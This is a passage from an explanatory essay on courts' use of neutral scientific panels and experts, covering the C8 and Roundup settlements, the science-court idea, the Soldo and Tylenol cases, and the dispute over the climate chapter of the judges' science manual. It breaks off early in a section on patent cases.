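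Both cases were class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of a large group. If a judge approves a settlement as fair, it generally binds every member of the group who has not opted out, including people who never heard of it.

### The C8 bargain

DuPont used C8, also known as PFOA, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. Baker (2021) reports in *C8 (PFOA) Medical Monitoring Program as Component of a Class Action Settlement* that the plant released several hundred tons of C8 into the air and the Ohio River, and that the chemical reached the drinking water of six water districts. Residents sued in a West Virginia court in August 2001. The class came to include about 80,000 people who had lived in the area for at least a year.

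The residents' main problem was that hardly anyone had studied C8's effects on people. The trial court ordered DuPont to pay for research, but an appeals court reversed the order in 2003. DuPont then agreed to fund research as part of a settlement. Lieff, Cabraser and colleagues (2020) recounted this history in *Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Settlement*, where they offered the C8 panel as a model for the Roundup panel.

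The two sides reached the settlement in November 2004, and the court approved it the following February. Lawyers for the class and for DuPont chose the panel jointly, according to West Virginia University's *Science Panel*. They picked three epidemiologists, Tony Fletcher, David Savitz and Kyle Steenland, and asked them to decide whether each disease had a "probable link" to C8. Under the settlement, a link was probable if the available scientific evidence made it more likely than not that a connection existed between C8 and the disease among class members, according to the C8 Science Panel's *Probable Link Evaluation of Autoimmune Disease* (2012).

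The parties had agreed beforehand on the consequences of each answer. If the panel found a link, DuPont could not deny that C8 could cause the disease, and class members who had the disease could sue. DuPont would also pay up to $235 million for medical tests to catch linked diseases early. If the panel found no link, class members lost the right to sue over that disease. Class members could not bring injury claims until the panel had finished, but DuPont paid for water filters in the meantime.

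Under the definition, the scientists would use the civil standard of proof and could find a link even if C8 had not doubled anyone's risk. Both points had caused disputes in the implant cases.

### Seven years of research

The implant panels had reviewed existing studies. Savitz told Holtcamp (2012), in *Pregnancy-Induced Hypertension “Probably Linked” to PFOA Contamination*, that the C8 panel had expected to do much the same, using published research and a survey of residents. The panel soon found too few studies of human health to review, so the panelists did their own.

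In 2005 and 2006, 69,030 people gave blood and a medical history for the survey. LIDS's *Leach v. E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. & Related Cases*, a case study of the litigation, puts the whole settlement at $405 million, including $70 million for a community health and education project, or about $1,000 for each person surveyed. DuPont also had to fund the panel's work, which LIDS describes only as a multimillion-dollar study.

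The panel needed to know how much C8 people had in their blood years earlier, before they fell ill, but a blood test shows only the current level. It therefore used the amount the plant had released, wind patterns, the flow of the river and groundwater, and people's past addresses to estimate the C8 in each person's water and then in their blood, year by year. It could do this for 28,541 residents and 3,713 plant workers.

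The panel also checked reported diagnoses against medical records. In the survey and interviews, 2,872 people reported rheumatoid arthritis, but the records confirmed only 348 of those cases. Many of the others probably had osteoarthritis, a more common condition that people often confuse with rheumatoid arthritis.

To reach its finding on ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, for example, the panel divided people into four equal groups by their total past exposure and compared each group's risk with that of the lowest-exposure group. The third column below applies the formula from the Oregon implant case, (RR − 1) / RR, to estimate the share of illness in each group that C8 would account for if the link is causal.

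| Exposure group | Relative risk, all 161 cases | Share due to C8 | Relative risk, 30 cases after the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1.0 | baseline | 1.0 |
| Second | 1.89 | 47% | 1.49 |
| Third | 2.58 | 61% | 1.84 |
| Highest | 3.18 | 69% | 2.18 |

The risk rose steadily with exposure. The last column shows the same pattern in people who became ill after joining the survey, but with only 30 cases it was not statistically significant. No one else had studied C8 and autoimmune disease, and there were no animal experiments, so the panel relied on this study alone.

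Because the panel tested so many diseases, some could look connected to C8 by luck. If a panel tested fifty diseases and C8 affected none of them, about two or three would still pass the usual 5 percent threshold. But for ulcerative colitis, the probability of a trend this strong arising by chance was less than 1 in 10,000, so luck is an unlikely explanation even after fifty tests. Bias in the data is harder to rule out with a single study. Under the settlement, the panel's conclusion did not have to pass a judge's admissibility review, but a party's expert who relied on one unreplicated study, without supporting laboratory evidence, might well have had trouble getting the same opinion admitted.

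By October 2012 the panel had linked C8 to six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol, and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It found no probable link for more than 40 others.

Fletcher said that some of the negative findings might mean C8 had no effect, while in others there were too few cases to tell. Medical records confirmed only 71 cases of lupus, for example, and the panel did not have enough data to analyze rarer autoimmune diseases. The contract treated both kinds of finding the same way. West Virginia Record's *Science Panel releases final C8 exposure reports, adds new disease to list* reported that class members could bring no claims over any disease the panel had not linked to C8. Class members with rare illnesses therefore lost their claims partly because there were too few cases to study.

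Later assessments of C8 and cancer mostly agree with the panel. In 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified C8 as carcinogenic to humans, based on animal experiments and biological changes in exposed people. Studies of people provided only "limited" evidence, for kidney and testicular cancer, which in IARC's terms means that a causal link is credible but chance or bias could still explain the results. A panel applying a more-likely-than-not standard can reasonably find a link on such evidence.

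### What DuPont could still dispute

DuPont responded to the findings by attributing the diseases to family history and lifestyle. Harry Deitzler, a lawyer for the class, answered that the panel had already taken such factors into account. His answer is right about exposed people as a group, because epidemiologists can adjust for other causes and show that they do not explain the higher rate of disease. It does not settle an individual case, since a particular patient may still have become ill because of family history.

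DuPont also argued that plaintiffs should have to prove they had taken in enough C8 to cause their disease. Edmund Sargus, the federal judge in Ohio who handled the injury suits, ruled in 2014 that the agreement did not allow this argument. Anyone in the class who had a linked disease could rely on the panel's finding, whatever their dose, though DuPont could still argue that something else had caused the illness. The ruling was generous to people in the lowest exposure group, whose risk the panel had used only as a baseline. But DuPont had agreed to a rule that would be wrong for some individuals, just as the class had agreed to one that ended claims for lack of data.

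Plaintiffs won all three trials that LIDS lists. Juries awarded $1.6 million for a kidney cancer in 2015, $5.6 million for a testicular cancer in 2016 and $12.5 million for another in January 2017. The last two awards included punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. In February 2017, DuPont and Chemours, a company DuPont had spun off, settled more than 3,500 suits for $670.7 million. The average was at most about $192,000 per suit, although people with cancer could expect much more than people with high cholesterol.

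The panel spared the parties from arguing in every trial about whether C8 could cause the disease. They still needed medical experts to argue about what had caused each plaintiff's illness, so LIDS goes too far in crediting the panel with eliminating the need for scientific witnesses.

### Bayer's binding panel

Monsanto introduced Roundup in 1974. When Bayer bought the company in 2018, it took on a growing number of lawsuits claiming that glyphosate, the active ingredient, caused non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Scientific bodies disagreed about the risk (Lieb, 2026, *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weed killer*). IARC had called glyphosate "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, while EPA considered it unlikely to cause cancer when used as directed. The federal cases went to Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco as an MDL. He thought there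 was a strong argument that nobody yet knew the answer, but he let juries hear the plaintiffs' experts. By mid-2020, plaintiffs had won all three trials, one in his court and two in state courts.

Bayer was settling tens of thousands of existing Roundup cases separately, but those settlements didn't cover people who might sue later. In June 2020, it agreed with a group of plaintiffs' lawyers on a class settlement for everyone who had been exposed to Roundup but had neither sued nor hired a lawyer. Some already had lymphoma, but most did not.

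Five scientists would have four years to decide whether it was more likely than not that Roundup could cause the disease. If so, they would also determine the lowest daily dose that could cause it. The parties would choose the members together or have an outside body choose them. If they could not agree on such a body, each side would pick two members, and those four would pick the fifth. The panel's answer would bind Monsanto and the class in later lawsuits. Bayer would pay $1.1 billion for diagnosis, research and grants to low-income patients. In return, class members would wait four years to sue and give up punitive damages.

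Lieff and colleagues presented the panel as a "knowledge remedy" like the one in the C8 case, but the Roundup panel would do no research and would only review evidence that other scientists had disputed for years. A finding in the plaintiffs' favor would also help only those who could prove they had exceeded the dose the panel identified, which would be difficult for a gardener who had never kept records.

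### Judge Chhabria's doubts

Before the deal's opponents had filed their briefs, Chhabria (2020) said in *Pretrial Order No. 214* that he was inclined to reject the deal. He questioned whether judges and juries could lawfully hand a decision about causation to scientists, even with both sides' consent. The proponents thought the existing system served nobody well, because different juries would answer the same scientific question differently and a plaintiff's fate would depend on the "luck of the jury pool". They also stressed that a jury would still decide what had caused each person's illness. The risk of inconsistent verdicts is a good argument for having one answer, but it doesn't explain why absent class members should have to accept an answer that no jury had given.

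He also worried that the science would change. Suppose the panel decided in 2023 that Roundup did not cause cancer, a reliable new study in 2028 strongly undermined that conclusion, and a user developed lymphoma in 2030. The user would still be bound by the panel's decision because they had not opted out in 2020. The proposal allowed the panel to ask permission to consider important evidence that appeared while it was working, but not a study published five years after it had finished.

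The C8 settlement had the same weakness. The panel did not link C8 to low birth weight, so class members could not sue over that condition. In 2022 a National Academies committee found sufficient evidence that PFAS, the family of chemicals that includes C8, are associated with reduced fetal and infant growth. The committee assessed associations for the whole family, so its finding did not prove the panel wrong. But class members could not use the new research in court, because their claims over low birth weight had been barred ten years earlier.

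Chhabria also could not see why class members would trade a jury trial and punitive damages for the panel when juries had been awarding plaintiffs large sums. He doubted that a migrant farmworker or a part-time gardener would find out about the settlement and have a real chance to consider it. The proponents had planned a publicity campaign, with posters in about 15,000 stores and radio announcements in three indigenous Mexican languages. They argued that most farmworkers would never learn of their rights without it. That may be true, but people can be told about a risk without being asked to give up part of a future lawsuit.

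### The advisory panel of 2021

The proponents withdrew the plan and in February 2021 proposed another worth up to $2 billion, including a fund of more than $1.3 billion for people with lymphoma. They amended it again in April after many other plaintiffs' lawyers objected. Bailey Glasser's lawyers wrote one brief against the deal on behalf of 93 law firms, according to the firm's *Glaring Flaws* (2021). The lawyers who had negotiated the deal stood to earn fees from it, while those who opposed it stood to earn fees from future lawsuits.

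The main change was that the panel would only advise. Anyone who became ill could take money from the fund or sue, and in a lawsuit the jury would hear the panel's opinion but could disagree with it.

| | C8 | Roundup, 2020 | Roundup, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 3 epidemiologists | 5 scientists from several fields | 7 members |
| If it finds a link | DuPont cannot deny general causation | Monsanto cannot deny it above a set dose | The jury hears the opinion |
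| If it finds none | Claims over that disease end | Class members cannot prove general causation | The jury hears the opinion |
| Punitive damages | Available | Given up | Given up |

Cabraser, Lieff and colleagues (2021), in *Reply in Support of Motion for Preliminary Approval of Proposed Class Settlement*, argued that this answered the earlier objections. They said that nobody would lose the right to a jury, that the parties could question the panel's work and challenge it in court, and that the panel could consider new evidence. A healthy person would not have to choose between the fund and a lawsuit until after a diagnosis. They also asked why opponents who called the science conclusive were so afraid of independent scientists.

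Chhabria rejected the deal on May 26, 2021, in *Pretrial Order No. 235* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California). He found it clearly unreasonable for people who were not yet ill. Experts for both sides had testified that lymphoma could take 10 or 15 years to appear, but the fund and the medical monitoring were set to last about four. Doctors generally could not detect the disease before symptoms began, so monitoring had limited value. Most healthy class members would therefore get little from the settlement, yet they would give up the right to seek punitive damages if they later fell ill.

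The proponents had replied that few of these people would get a trial soon anyway. Chhabria thought this missed the point, because most cases settle, and a company pays less to settle a claim that carries no risk of punitive damages.

He reasoned similarly that an advisory opinion, even from a fair panel, was a bigger concession than it first seemed. Monsanto wanted one, he wrote, because it had lost the "battle of the experts" in three trials, and a panel that doubted the link could weaken future plaintiffs at trial and in negotiations.

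Chhabria counted a neutral opinion as a loss for the class because the existing contest between party experts favored the class. He did not say that the panel would be biased or mistaken, which makes his reasoning uncomfortable for anyone who wants courts to get the science right. But in reviewing the settlement, he had to ask whether it was good for class members who had not taken part in negotiating it, and a more accurate answer was not necessarily good for them.

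He also thought the publicity would mislead people. The proposed notice first told people exposed to weedkillers that they could benefit from a $2 billion settlement, then said that people diagnosed with lymphoma could receive up to $200,000. A healthy reader would probably conclude that the notice did not concern them and miss the deadline to opt out.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Re* (2022), Chhabria was inclined in April 2022 to approve a class settlement over Roundup in another case, as long as the notice made clear that people could still sue if they became ill.

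### Durnell and the 2026 settlement

Cabraser and colleagues had warned that Monsanto might win on preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Five years later, on June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto on that ground by 7 to 2 in *Monsanto v. Durnell*. A jury had awarded $1.25 million to John Durnell, a Missouri man with lymphoma who had used Roundup for about 20 years, because the label carried no cancer warning.

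Hjelmaas explains the reasoning in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. The federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labeling requirements that differ from federal ones. EPA had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and Monsanto could not change it without EPA's permission. Justice Brett Kavanaugh therefore concluded that a state jury could not hold the company liable for omitting the warning. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissented, arguing that the statute itself prohibits labels without adequate warnings, even on products EPA has registered, and that Missouri law required nothing more.

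The justices did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer, and their ruling made the answer matter less. If Chhabria had approved the 2020 deal, its panel would probably have reported around 2025. Even if the panel had found a link, class members who then sued would have lost their main claim a year or so later. They could still have argued that the product was defectively designed or that Monsanto was negligent or dishonest. Smolak, in *After Durnell, Connecting Science And Causation Will Be Key*, expects the remaining claims to depend even more on expert proof of causation. In October 2026, in the first Roundup verdict after *Durnell*, a Missouri jury rejected such claims.

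Bayer had meanwhile taken its next class settlement to a state court in St. Louis, where Judge Timothy Boyer approved it on November 20, 2026. The company will pay up to $7.25 billion over as many as 21 years. The deal covers people exposed before February 17, 2026, including those who become ill later. Average payments range from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on how people used Roundup, their age at diagnosis and how sick they are. Claimants can therefore be paid without anyone deciding whether Roundup causes cancer. Opponents can still appeal.

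In May, Chhabria (2026) wrote in *Order Denying Motion for Injunctive or Declaratory Relief* that the agreement raised "many substantive and procedural concerns". He had no power to stop the state court, but he said plaintiffs in his MDL would be free to argue that the agreement did not bind them. Gerson Smoger, a lawyer who opposed the deal, complained that it tied future patients to its terms for decades, without punitive damages, while Roundup stayed on the market.

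These events make the 2021 proposal look somewhat better than it did to Chhabria. He had written that Bayer was wealthy, in no danger of bankruptcy, and losing trials "left and right". By the time Boyer considered the 2026 settlement, juries had ruled for both sides, and he thought Bayer might file for bankruptcy protection if he rejected it. People who developed lymphoma between 2021 and 2025 might have been better off with a payment from the 2021 fund. But that fund was to last only four years, so it would have been worth little to someone who falls ill in 2035, while the 2026 settlement at least provides money for that long.

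### Why consent worked for C8

The C8 settlement also bound healthy people to a panel's answer about diseases they did not yet have, so the presence of healthy class members cannot by itself explain why the Roundup proposals failed. Residents of the six water districts could judge what they were giving up better than Roundup users could. They knew where they lived and what water they drank, and lawyers could reach them. The number of people who joined the survey was about 86 percent of the size of the class. Roundup users were spread across the country, and many did not know they were in a class.

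The C8 class also gave up less than Roundup users would have. Without new research, its members could hardly have proved any claim, so a finding of no link would have deprived them only of lawsuits they would probably have lost. In exchange, they got the research, cleaner water and the right to seek punitive damages if the panel found a link. Roundup users would have given up punitive damages whatever the panel found, without knowing how Monsanto would behave while it continued to sell the product.

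Timing mattered too. When DuPont and the residents agreed to the C8 panel, there was too little human evidence for either side to predict the result safely, so both had reason to take the risk. By 2020 the Roundup plaintiffs had won three trials with their own experts, so they had little to gain from a neutral panel and much to lose. A judge responsible for protecting absent class members therefore had good reason to ask why their lawyers had agreed to one.

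## Attempts to make neutral science routine: expert rosters and the judges' science manual

Judge Pointer's selectors spent six months phoning around to find four scientists for the implant litigation, and nobody could reuse their work in the next case. Since the 1960s, people who wanted courts and officials to get neutral scientific advice have looked for more permanent arrangements. They have proposed a standing "science court", kept lists of scientists willing to help judges, and written a manual to teach judges the basics. Only the manual came into wide use, and in 2026 one of its chapters became the subject of a political fight.

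### The science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, described his idea to a House subcommittee in March 1967, according to Field, in *Science Courts*. Officials had to make decisions about new technologies while scientists contradicted each other in public. One of his examples was whether supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer. In 1976 a presidential task force that he headed worked out a procedure:

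1. Each side of the dispute would have a case manager, an expert who argued for its scientific position and submitted statements of fact.
2. The opposing case manager could accept or challenge each statement. Any statement that nobody challenged would go into the results.
3. The two sides would argue about the rest at a public hearing run by a neutral referee.
4. A panel of scientists would give its opinion on the challenged statements. They would be established experts in neighboring fields, so that they could follow the argument without having taken part in it.

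The panel would advise officials and the public but would not recommend a policy. It was a court only in name, because it could not decide anyone's legal rights.

Kantrowitz cared most about keeping facts separate from values. He wanted scientists to report what they knew and leave decisions to elected officials. He was still defending this separation in 1995, in *The Separation of Facts*: "When the acceptance of facts is determined by anybody's values, we depart from science."

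The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, who likes the idea of a science court, rejects this strict division in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022). There are good reasons to agree with her. Scientists have to decide how much evidence they need before calling something a fact, and that depends partly on which mistake would be worse. Arnold Brown gave two different answers about Lake Superior for this reason. Someone also has to choose the questions. Pointer told his panel to ignore local injuries from implants, so its findings, however accurate, left out what the Institute of Medicine later considered the bigger problem.

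The objection shows that the separation can never be complete, but a partial one is still useful. A panel can state the standard of proof it applied, and readers who would accept weaker evidence can then draw their own conclusion.

Kantrowitz also worried that people test their hopes but not their fears. People who hope a technology will work build it and find out, but fears often lead to restrictions that prevent the experiment, so untested fears accumulate. His argument is reasonable for most technologies but poor when the fear is that the experiment itself would kill everyone.

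Nobody ever tested the full procedure. Its backers told a public meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, that they had "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth". The Federation of American Scientists later organized a small version to advise the World Bank on global warming. One participant wrote in The Scientist's *Science Court* that the experience was discouraging and complained that it was litigious and adversarial. Kantrowitz had borrowed the contest between advocates from the courts, and judges try to avoid that contest when they appoint a neutral expert.

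### Lists of willing experts

At the 1998 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), Justice Breyer asked, "Where is one to find a truly neutral expert?" Oncology News International's *Judges Urged to Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses* reported that he listed this among judges' reasons for not appointing their own experts. The AAAS responded with a pilot project called Court Appointed Scientific Experts (CASE). When a judge asked for an expert, the project looked for scientists who were qualified and willing to serve, as Hess explains. The judge then made the appointment.

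CASE solved the problem of finding experts, but the 1993 survey had shown that something else held most judges back. When the project started, Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center told The Christian Science Monitor (*When trial judges need a science teacher*) that some judges thought they already understood the evidence well enough, a view that a list of names could not change.

Judges still rarely appointed neutral experts. Lloyd Dixon, who had studied how federal judges handled expert evidence after *Daubert*, told UPI (2002) that he had found only a tiny number of them. Even Judge Pamela Rymer, who chaired the CASE advisory committee, did not expect much growth. She said in Fleischer-Black's *Inexact Science* (2003) that judges were under pressure to keep cases moving and might see another participant as another delay. Two decades later, Fancy Comma's *Bringing Trustworthy Science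 to Courts* (2024) reported that Joe Cecil, who had surveyed judges for the Federal Judicial Center, described the history of court-appointed experts as "unbroken failures" and "very modest successes".

Cecil thought that many judges feared handing the decision to someone else. They had some reason to, since he had found that courts ruled in line with their appointed experts in 56 of 58 cases. The experts did not necessarily decide those cases, because some of the judges would have reached the same result alone. The finding also doesn't show what a judge should do when the appointed experts disagree.

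### Soldo v. Sandoz: when the neutral experts disagree

Lisa Soldo was 28 when she had a stroke in January 1991, about three weeks after giving birth, that left her half-paralyzed. She blamed Parlodel, a drug she had taken to stop producing milk, and sued its maker, Sandoz, which later became part of Novartis. Novartis named 24 expert witnesses and Soldo named 12.

In October 1999 Judge Donald Lee of Pittsburgh told the lawyers that he had asked Duke University for help. Duke kept a registry, similar in purpose to CASE, of scholars who seldom testified but were willing to assist judges. While he waited, Lee held a seven-day hearing on the parties' experts, which cost Soldo's side $75,000. The search for people without conflicts of interest lasted until the end of 2000.

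Lee appointed neurologist William Powers, clinical pharmacologist David Flockhart, and epidemiologist David Savitz, who later sat on the C8 panel. Lee asked them whether Soldo's experts had used a scientifically reliable method to conclude that Parlodel can cause strokes and had caused her stroke, according to *Soldo v. Sandoz Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, 2003).

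By December 2001 he had three reports, and they disagreed. Savitz and Powers thought Soldo's two main experts had claimed more than the evidence supported. Flockhart agreed about one, the neurologist Denis Petro, but thought the toxicologist Kenneth Kulig had combined the evidence correctly.

Kulig had no population study showing that Parlodel raised the risk of stroke after childbirth. He relied on several weaker kinds of evidence, including reports of individual patients, animal experiments and the effects of chemically related drugs. Lee found a flaw in each. For instance, the patient reports had no comparison group, and the animals had received much higher doses. He wrote that experts "cannot lump together lots of hollow evidence and reach a reliable conclusion." He thought that without statistical evidence, the causal link had to be as obvious as when a tornado injures someone.

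In January 2003 Lee excluded both experts and ruled for Novartis without a trial. He also rejected his own pharmacologist's report, which he thought was speculative and had the same flaws as Kulig's. In a footnote, he acknowledged adopting most of Novartis's proposed findings almost word for word.

Flockhart told Fleischer-Black that every scientist has to talk about possibilities and probabilities, but that pharmacologists cannot quantify them as well as epidemiologists can. He also warned that epidemiology describes averages and can miss what matters in a particular patient. Greenlick had made a similar point to Judge Jones in Oregon.

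Lee was entitled to disagree with Flockhart, because appointed experts only advise and the judge decides what is reliable. But the two-to-one majority should not have counted for much. Lee had picked one expert from each field, and toxicology is a branch of pharmacology, so the only neutral expert from Kulig's discipline had approved of his method. A second pharmacologist might have tied the vote. It would have been more useful to ask the three experts to confer, as the national implant panel did, and explain whether they disagreed about the evidence or about how much evidence a scientist needs to draw a conclusion. Flockhart's comments suggest that they disagreed about how much was needed.

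A witness testifying about an unprecedented catastrophe would be in much the same position as Kulig. They could describe a mechanism and point to similar cases, but they would have no group of past victims to compare with other people. If the judge treats statistics as the normal form of proof, the witness is at a serious disadvantage even when a neutral expert supports them.

Soldo's case had other weaknesses. She had no record of filling the prescription, and a hospital test had found a large amount of amphetamines in her urine, which gave Novartis another possible cause to cite. She appealed, arguing that a jury should resolve a legitimate disagreement between neutral experts. The case settled in June 2003, before the appeals court heard it, for a five-figure sum that was less than either side had spent on the hearing.

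The appointed experts had cost the parties only $21,793.75, but the process had taken two years. Lee had hoped that his ruling would guide other judges with Parlodel cases, but most of them had ruled on the science while he was waiting. Soldo's lawyer pointed out that the neutral experts should have reviewed the material before the expensive hearing. Even Novartis's lawyer, who had won, disliked the use of outsiders and preferred cross-examination. Lee was satisfied, and said it had given him "creature comfort" to consult impartial people.

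### A manual for every judge

The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* avoids most of these problems because a judge can consult it without appointing anyone. The first edition came out in 1994, the year after *Daubert*. Each chapter introduces a field, such as epidemiology or DNA identification, and explains how its methods work and where they go wrong. Later editions added engineering, neuroscience and mental health. The fourth edition, dated December 31, 2025, has new chapters on computer science, artificial intelligence and climate science.

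The Federal Judicial Center and the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine produced the last two editions of the manual together. Specialists write the chapters, and a committee of judges and scientists oversees them. Marcia McNutt, president of the National Academy of Sciences, said that a separate group of judges and scientists then reviewed the climate chapter anonymously, according to Eos' *Climate Science Has No Place in Scientific Reference Manual for Judges* (2026).

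Nancy Gertner, a retired federal judge, told Eos that she had used the manual for context and "to supplement, and sometimes to supplant, what the lawyers were telling me." She said it often covered the broad issues better than they did. Using the manual this way could raise the same objection as a technical adviser's private briefing, but the manual is public, so lawyers know what the judge is likely to have learned and can challenge it.

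A judge cannot learn from a general textbook whether Parlodel causes strokes. A biased chapter could also do more damage than a biased adviser, because it could affect every case in its field rather than just one.

### The climate chapter

Jessica Wentz, an environmental lawyer, and Radley Horton, a climate scientist, wrote the 90-page climate chapter. Both were affiliated with Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law. Among other topics, the chapter covered attribution science, which estimates how much human emissions contributed to a particular change in the climate or weather disaster. Attribution is likely to matter in many of the nearly two dozen cases in which cities and states are suing fossil fuel companies for damages.

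On January 29, 2026, Republican state attorneys general (27, by Eos's count) asked the Federal Judicial Center to withdraw the chapter. They called it "advocacy-based" and complained that its authors seemed not to have consulted anyone who disagreed with their view of the scientific consensus. They noted, for example, that the chapter did not cite the experts behind the Energy Department's skeptical climate report.

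Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Cuts Climate Part of Science Manual After Backlash* (2026) reported that Judge Robin Rosenberg, the center's director, replied on February 6 in one sentence that the center had omitted the chapter, and gave no reason.

Twenty-eight people who wrote other parts of the manual called this a "political attack" in an open letter. According to Earth.Org's *'Political Attack'* (2026), they argued that without the chapter, judges would find it harder to recognize when paid witnesses cite the literature selectively, which could hurt both sides. David Faigman, a law school dean, told Eos that a neutral reference should present a field in a balanced way but need not include every view. He said a chapter on the measles vaccine, for example, would not have to include people who oppose vaccines.

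With this argument, Faigman answers the complaint about missing dissenters but not a more serious criticism about Michael Burger, the director of the Sabin Center. Burger also works with a law firm that represents most of the cities and counties suing the companies. On September 30, House Judiciary Committee staff published emails about his role, which Pielke (2026) describes from a critic's point of view in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies*.

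In December 2022 an adviser at the National Academies invited Burger to write the chapter and suggested basing it on a law review article Burger had written with Wentz and Horton. Burger disclosed his work on the lawsuits. In March 2023 the Federal Judicial Center told him that the oversight committee did not think he should be an author, and asked Wentz and Horton to continue. The committee also warned them that bias might slip into the discussion of attribution. Burger kept helping with the drafting "behind the scenes", as he put it. Pielke calculates that more than 40 percent of the text on attributing extreme weather was copied or lightly reworded from the earlier article. The chapter acknowledged the article in a footnote.

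This was a failure of neutrality, because the committee had identified a conflict of interest but had no effective way to keep the person out. The implant panel's selectors would probably have rejected Burger's two co-authors as well, since they wanted scientists who had never taken a public position on the dispute. This doesn't make the chapter's science wrong. Wentz and Horton said it had gone through the same extensive review as every other chapter, and reviewers can catch errors no matter who wrote the draft.

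The Federal Judicial Center also handled the removal badly. It acted about a week after a complaint from officials on one side of a political dispute, and long before the emails became public. When the implant plaintiffs attacked one of his experts, Pointer examined the contacts and explained his decision. Rosenberg explained nothing, so outsiders could not tell whether she had found a fault in the chapter or given in to pressure. The center could have asked new reviewers to check the disputed passages and published their findings.

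The National Academies at first kept the chapter on their own website, although Gertner said most judges use the center's version. In March another group of Republican attorneys general asked the Trump administration to revoke federal grants to both institutions. House Republicans asked in May for an investigation into whether to bar the academies from all federal funding. In July President Trump ordered officials to look at the academies' contracts and grants, according to *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026).

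On August 7 the National Academy of Sciences announced an independent review of how it had produced the chapter and took the chapter off the website in the meantime. The National Academies' *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) states that the review is "not about the validity of climate science." The academy announced on October 15 that the review had begun.

The emails show there was something to investigate. But the academy announced its review only weeks after the president threatened its funding, so even a fair result will look suspect to one side or the other. A permanent source of neutral advice needs permanent funding, and whoever controls that funding can threaten to cut it. Rule 706 experts are less exposed to this pressure because a judge appoints them for a single case and the parties usually pay them.

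### Tylenol: a mass tort with party experts alone

In most large injury cases, judges still have only the manual and the parties' own witnesses. The Tylenol litigation is a recent example. Parents and children claimed that acetaminophen, the drug's active ingredient, had caused autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) when women took it during pregnancy. Judge Denise Cote in New York oversaw the MDL. As in the implant litigation, the cases depended on general causation.

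Scientists disagreed about the evidence. The FDA had reviewed the research repeatedly since 2014. It noted that some studies found an association, but their limitations and inconsistent results kept it from deciding whether the drug was the cause. In 2021, 13 authors and 78 other signatories urged pregnant women to use acetaminophen cautiously but did not conclude that it causes either condition. Other scientists replied that the evidence was too weak for such a warning and that untreated pain and fever can also harm a fetus.

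Cote accepted that the plaintiffs' five experts were well qualified, but in December 2023 she excluded them all, finding that they had not applied their methods reliably to very mixed evidence. She later excluded a sixth. More than 500 cases ended with her rulings, according to Schachtman Law's *Acetaminophen*.

On July 13, 2026, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit revived the acetaminophen litigation in *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co*. They were deciding how closely a trial judge may examine the conclusions of a qualified expert who uses an accepted method. Judge Guido Calabresi stressed that they were not deciding whether acetaminophen causes autism or ADHD.

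Much of the argument concerned the Bradford Hill criteria, which epidemiologists use to judge whether an association is causal. They include the strength of the association, whether different studies agree, and whether higher doses bring higher risk. No single criterion is essential, so two competent people can weigh them differently. The court held that Cote should have admitted three of the experts because scientists in the field could reasonably read the evidence as they did. It upheld her exclusion of two others. One had not properly weighed the Bradford Hill criteria, and the other had not explained how he got from the studies to the dose and duration he considered risky. The court told Cote to reconsider the sixth.

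David Bernstein, a law professor writing in Reason, thought the judges had used outdated precedents and substituted their own view for Cote's, when they should have reversed only for clear error. He objected most to their description of gatekeeping as protection against "junk science". Rule 702 also requires judges to exclude respectable but unreliable testimony. Eric Alexander, a defense lawyer, added in Drug & Device Law's *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal* (2026) that the court had neglected the burden of proof, which the 2023 amendment spelled out.

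Bernstein is right that the sentence sets a lower bar than the rule does, but the decision itself was stricter than the sentence. The court upheld the exclusion of two experts who had used recognized methods but applied them poorly. Their work wasn't junk science, but it had the kind of flaw judges must look for under Rule 702.

The appeal depended on whether reasonable scientists could hold the views of the plaintiffs' experts, and a neutral expert could have helped answer that question. Experts hired by the parties are poor evidence of the range of reasonable opinion. Bernard Goldstein, a physician who spoke at the 1998 AAAS meeting, said that scientific opinion on most issues forms a bell curve and that lawyers hire witnesses from its two ends. Two opposing witnesses therefore look much the same to a judge whether the field is evenly divided or nearly unanimous. Pointer had asked his implant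 panel whether other qualified scientists could responsibly disagree with it, and Cote could have asked a single epidemiologist the same question.

The Second Circuit's approach would also change how courts handle a split like the one in *Soldo*, where Lee treated Flockhart as outvoted. Under *Rutledge*, a neutral pharmacologist's approval of Kulig's method would be a strong reason to let a jury hear Kulig.

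## Patent cases: technical advisers and court-appointed experts

A judge in a patent case has to settle part of the technical argument personally, whereas a judge in a drug case can let the jury hear both sides when scientists reasonably disagree, as the Second Circuit wanted in the Tylenol litigation. Every patent ends with numbered sentences called claims, which define what the owner can stop others from making or using. In *Markman v. Westview* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the judge decides what the claims mean. The jury then decides whether a claim is valid and whether the defendant's product infringes it, meaning that the product has every feature the claim describes or an equivalent.

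The meaning of one word can decide a patent case. Markman had patented a system for tracking clothes at a dry cleaner's, and the claims used the word "inventory". Westview's rival system recorded invoice totals but did not track the clothes. The trial judge read "inventory" to mean articles of clothing, so Westview won.

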